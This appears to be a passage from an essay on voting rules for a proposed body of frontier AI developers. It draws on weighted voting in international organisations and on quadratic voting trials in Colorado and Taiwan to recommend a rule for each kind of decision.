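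Weighted votes spread after the First World War in organisations that regulated commodity trade, where imports and exports provided an obvious measure of size. The IMF and the World Bank adopted them at the end of the Second World War. In the following period, about 45 per cent of intergovernmental organisations used majority voting, 35 per cent unanimity and 20 per cent weighted votes.

Each voting rule makes some states more willing to join and others less so. Under unanimity no state can be outvoted, so states join easily and tend to comply, but the organisation acts slowly. Majority voting lets it act faster, but powerful states are reluctant to accept it. Weighted votes attract powerful states but leave weaker ones open to exploitation, and members comply less.

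Powerful states have responded to this trade-off in different ways. They accepted equal votes in the United Nations General Assembly but made sure its resolutions would not be binding. The United States refused to join the International Seabed Authority, which regulates deep-sea mining, after failing to get weighted votes there. The Authority instead divides its council into four chambers, including one for large investors in mining and one for developing countries. Most substantive decisions need the support of two thirds of the council, and a majority of any chamber can block them.

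Intelsat is closest to the case of a dominant AI developer. The United States could have built a satellite system alone, but it gave up some control to get the diplomatic benefits of an international one. In the early years, the United States always had more than half the votes. On important matters, if the members could not agree unanimously, it needed another 12.5 per cent of the votes from other members, which meant winning over at least some Europeans. After 60 days, the requirement for some decisions, such as budgets and launches, fell to 8.5 per cent, which the United States could reach without European votes, so the Europeans could only delay those decisions.

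ITER, the international project to build an experimental fusion reactor, is a more recent example of how misleading vote shares can be. The EU has 45.6 per cent of the votes and six other members have 9.1 per cent each. If ITER took all its decisions by simple majority, the EU could win with any one partner and would have 84 per cent of the power by the Banzhaf index. ITER's members protect themselves by requiring unanimity for the budget, new members and many other decisions.

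The Standards Authority for Frontier AI plans to issue voluntary standards, so its founders can accept equal votes for much the same reason that powerful states accept them in the General Assembly. If the Authority later gained the power to block releases, the developers with the most to lose would probably demand heavier votes or a veto. Members could agree more easily on a voting rule for binding decisions before anyone knew which models those decisions would affect.

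### Directors from outside the industry

A body can also add independent directors, which changes who votes rather than how the developers' votes are counted. Suppose the example body sets up a board with one seat for each of the five developers and six seats for independent directors. Developer A then has 9 per cent of the power. Even if all five developers agree, they need the support of one independent director, and the six independents can pass a rule that every developer opposes.

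This also gives some weight to people who have no compute and would get no credits. Gavi, an international partnership that provides vaccines in poorer countries, has a board with this kind of mixture. Forethought lists five seats for donor countries, five for developing countries, and one each for civil society, research institutes and the vaccine industry. The industry takes part but cannot outvote the countries that pay for or receive vaccines.

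There is some evidence that outsiders help. Forethought summarises a survey of about 1,000 delegates to some 50 international organisations. The delegates tended to see an organisation as more legitimate if it gave access to non-state participants. They thought organisations solved problems better if they had an autonomous staff, and worse if they decided by consensus. The survey recorded the opinions of people inside the organisations and did not measure results.

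The method of appointment can undo the benefit. If the members elected the independents with votes in proportion to compute, A could choose all six. An outside panel could instead appoint them for a single fixed term, so they would not need a developer's support to keep their seats. They should also own no shares in any developer. And they would need their own technical staff, or they would depend on the developers to understand the models.

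### Colorado's votes on spending

None of these rules shows which of many proposals members care about most. Quadratic voting has its longest track record in this use, and in the main trials every voter had the same number of credits.

In spring 2019, more than 100 bills in Colorado's legislature were competing for $40 million, and funding them all would have cost over $120 million. House Democrats had tried to rank such bills the year before by giving each member 15 votes to spread over 15 bills. The Colorado Sun reported that this produced a "big blob" of bills with about the same support. In 2019, the 41 members had 100 credits each to divide among 107 bills. According to BloombergQuint's *A New Way of Voting That Makes Zealotry Expensive*, nobody spent all 100 credits on one bill, which would have bought ten votes.

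The vote produced a much clearer ranking, with a bill on equal pay for women at the top. But proposals to legalise sports betting and permanently end certain tax refunds received few votes, even though they were among the most significant of the session. Chris Hansen, the representative who organised the vote, thought his colleagues had saved their credits because they expected those bills to get funding anyway. Quadratic voting theory predicts this behaviour, since a vote is very unlikely to change an outcome that seems certain.

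Party leaders still made the final choice and funded some bills with low rankings, such as an overhaul of the sales tax system. Hansen said many of the bills would "undoubtedly" have received money under any procedure. The Senate's Democrats ranked their favourite bills instead, and Senator Rachel Zenzinger thought this simpler method led to a similar outcome. Nobody can tell from the two rankings what difference the voting rule made, because different people voted and House members mostly chose bills from their own chamber.

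RadicalxChange, a foundation that Weyl helped to launch, supplied the software for later trials, which it describes in *Quadratic Voting in Colorado*. In 2020 a group of ten public and private agencies used quadratic voting to compare 19 proposals on behavioural health. The vote showed strong support for a new state agency, which the governor then endorsed. In other cases, the governor's office did not adopt the results. Democrats in both chambers used the method in 2021, and Senate Republicans joined them in 2022.

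In *Plural Voting in the Colorado State Legislature*, RadicalxChange concludes that the trials consistently gave leaders a clear picture of members' priorities. RadicalxChange has an interest in that conclusion. The Denver District Court's *Order Re* (2024), which ended the secret votes, notes that it destroyed the individual score sheets after adding them up. Researchers therefore can't check the conclusion against individual ballots, or find out whether members traded votes or how often a few enthusiasts put a bill near the top.

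Former senator Kerry Donovan blamed the secret ballot for the failure of her 2022 bill on wildfire investigations, according to KUNC's *Colorado Democrats are eliminating secrecy from a survey* (2024). After the ruling, Democrats switched to an online survey that published each member's choices. About 320 bills were then competing for $25 million.

### Taiwan's Presidential Hackathon

Taiwan has tried quadratic voting with far more people. Its Presidential Hackathon is a yearly contest for projects that improve public services, often using government data. According to PDIS's *When We Wish Together We Accomplish Together* (2020), each citizen who verified their identity received 99 points to divide among the teams they liked best. Ten votes for one team would have required 100 points, so nobody could give a team more than nine.

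About 2,000 people took part in the 2019 vote, according to the Presidential Hackathon's *提案說明會* (2020). A year later, 9,536 people voted. The Presidential Hackathon's *民眾平方投票結果 公告* lists the number of voters and votes for each project, which shows how the quadratic rule worked in practice. A project on the supply of protective masks received 3,633 votes from 452 people, about eight each, and finished ahead of a fishing project that received 3,361 votes from 835 people.

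It is less clear that the 452 people cared more. Points had no use outside the contest, so someone who logged in only to help a friend's team gave up nothing by casting nine votes for it.

Some voters may also have coordinated. Five projects related to the sea each had between 818 and 970 voters, more than any other project, and averaged about four votes per voter. Someone who divides 99 points evenly among five projects can cast four votes for each. One large group may therefore have supported all five, but the totals don't show who voted for what.

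The public vote only improved a team's chances with a panel of judges and did not decide the contest. The project with the most public votes, 4,269, is not among the five winners the Presidential Hackathon lists for 2020. The most popular winner came eleventh in the public vote, and another had only 234 votes.

The organisers used the same system in 2021. The Presidential Hackathon's *民眾平方投票說明* (2021) told voters they could change their ballots until the vote closed. Elsewhere, the German branch of the political party Volt has used quadratic voting to rank topics for its manifesto, and the city council of Gramado in Brazil has used it to set priorities for the year.

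These trials show that legislators and ordinary citizens can use the system and that it produces a ranking. They did not measure whether votes matched what people would give up, or whether another method would have led to worse decisions. They also provide little evidence about binding votes among a few competitors, one of which has most of the resources.

### A rule for each task

A body of AI developers has one task that closely resembles Colorado's. Each year it has to choose which tests to develop and which kinds of incident to study first, without enough money or staff for everything. Quadratic voting with equal credits suits this task well because there are many options, a mistake is easy to correct the next year, and A has no more credits than D. However, a low ranking may only mean that everyone expected a project to go ahead.

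Voluntary standards need only a simple majority with one vote per member, since a member that loses can decline to follow them. For binding standards, the double majority that takes at least two opponents to block is a better choice. It protects A from a rule that only the three smallest members want, but does not let A block a rule that all the others support.

A limit on capability needs the same protection against a single veto, and it also affects people outside the industry. A board on which independent directors outnumber the developers should therefore vote on how much risk to accept. Some developers might refuse to join on those terms. If so, the body could start with recommendations and make them binding later, but until then it would have no power over a member that ignored them.

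Changes to the charter need the four-of-five threshold, because a simple majority could otherwise rewrite every other protection. Allocating votes by contribution, with a cap, is most defensible when members are deciding how to spend their own fees, because the largest contributor has the most money at risk. Storable votes could replace quadratic voting for a short series of routine decisions if members found the squaring confusing or had begun to trade votes.
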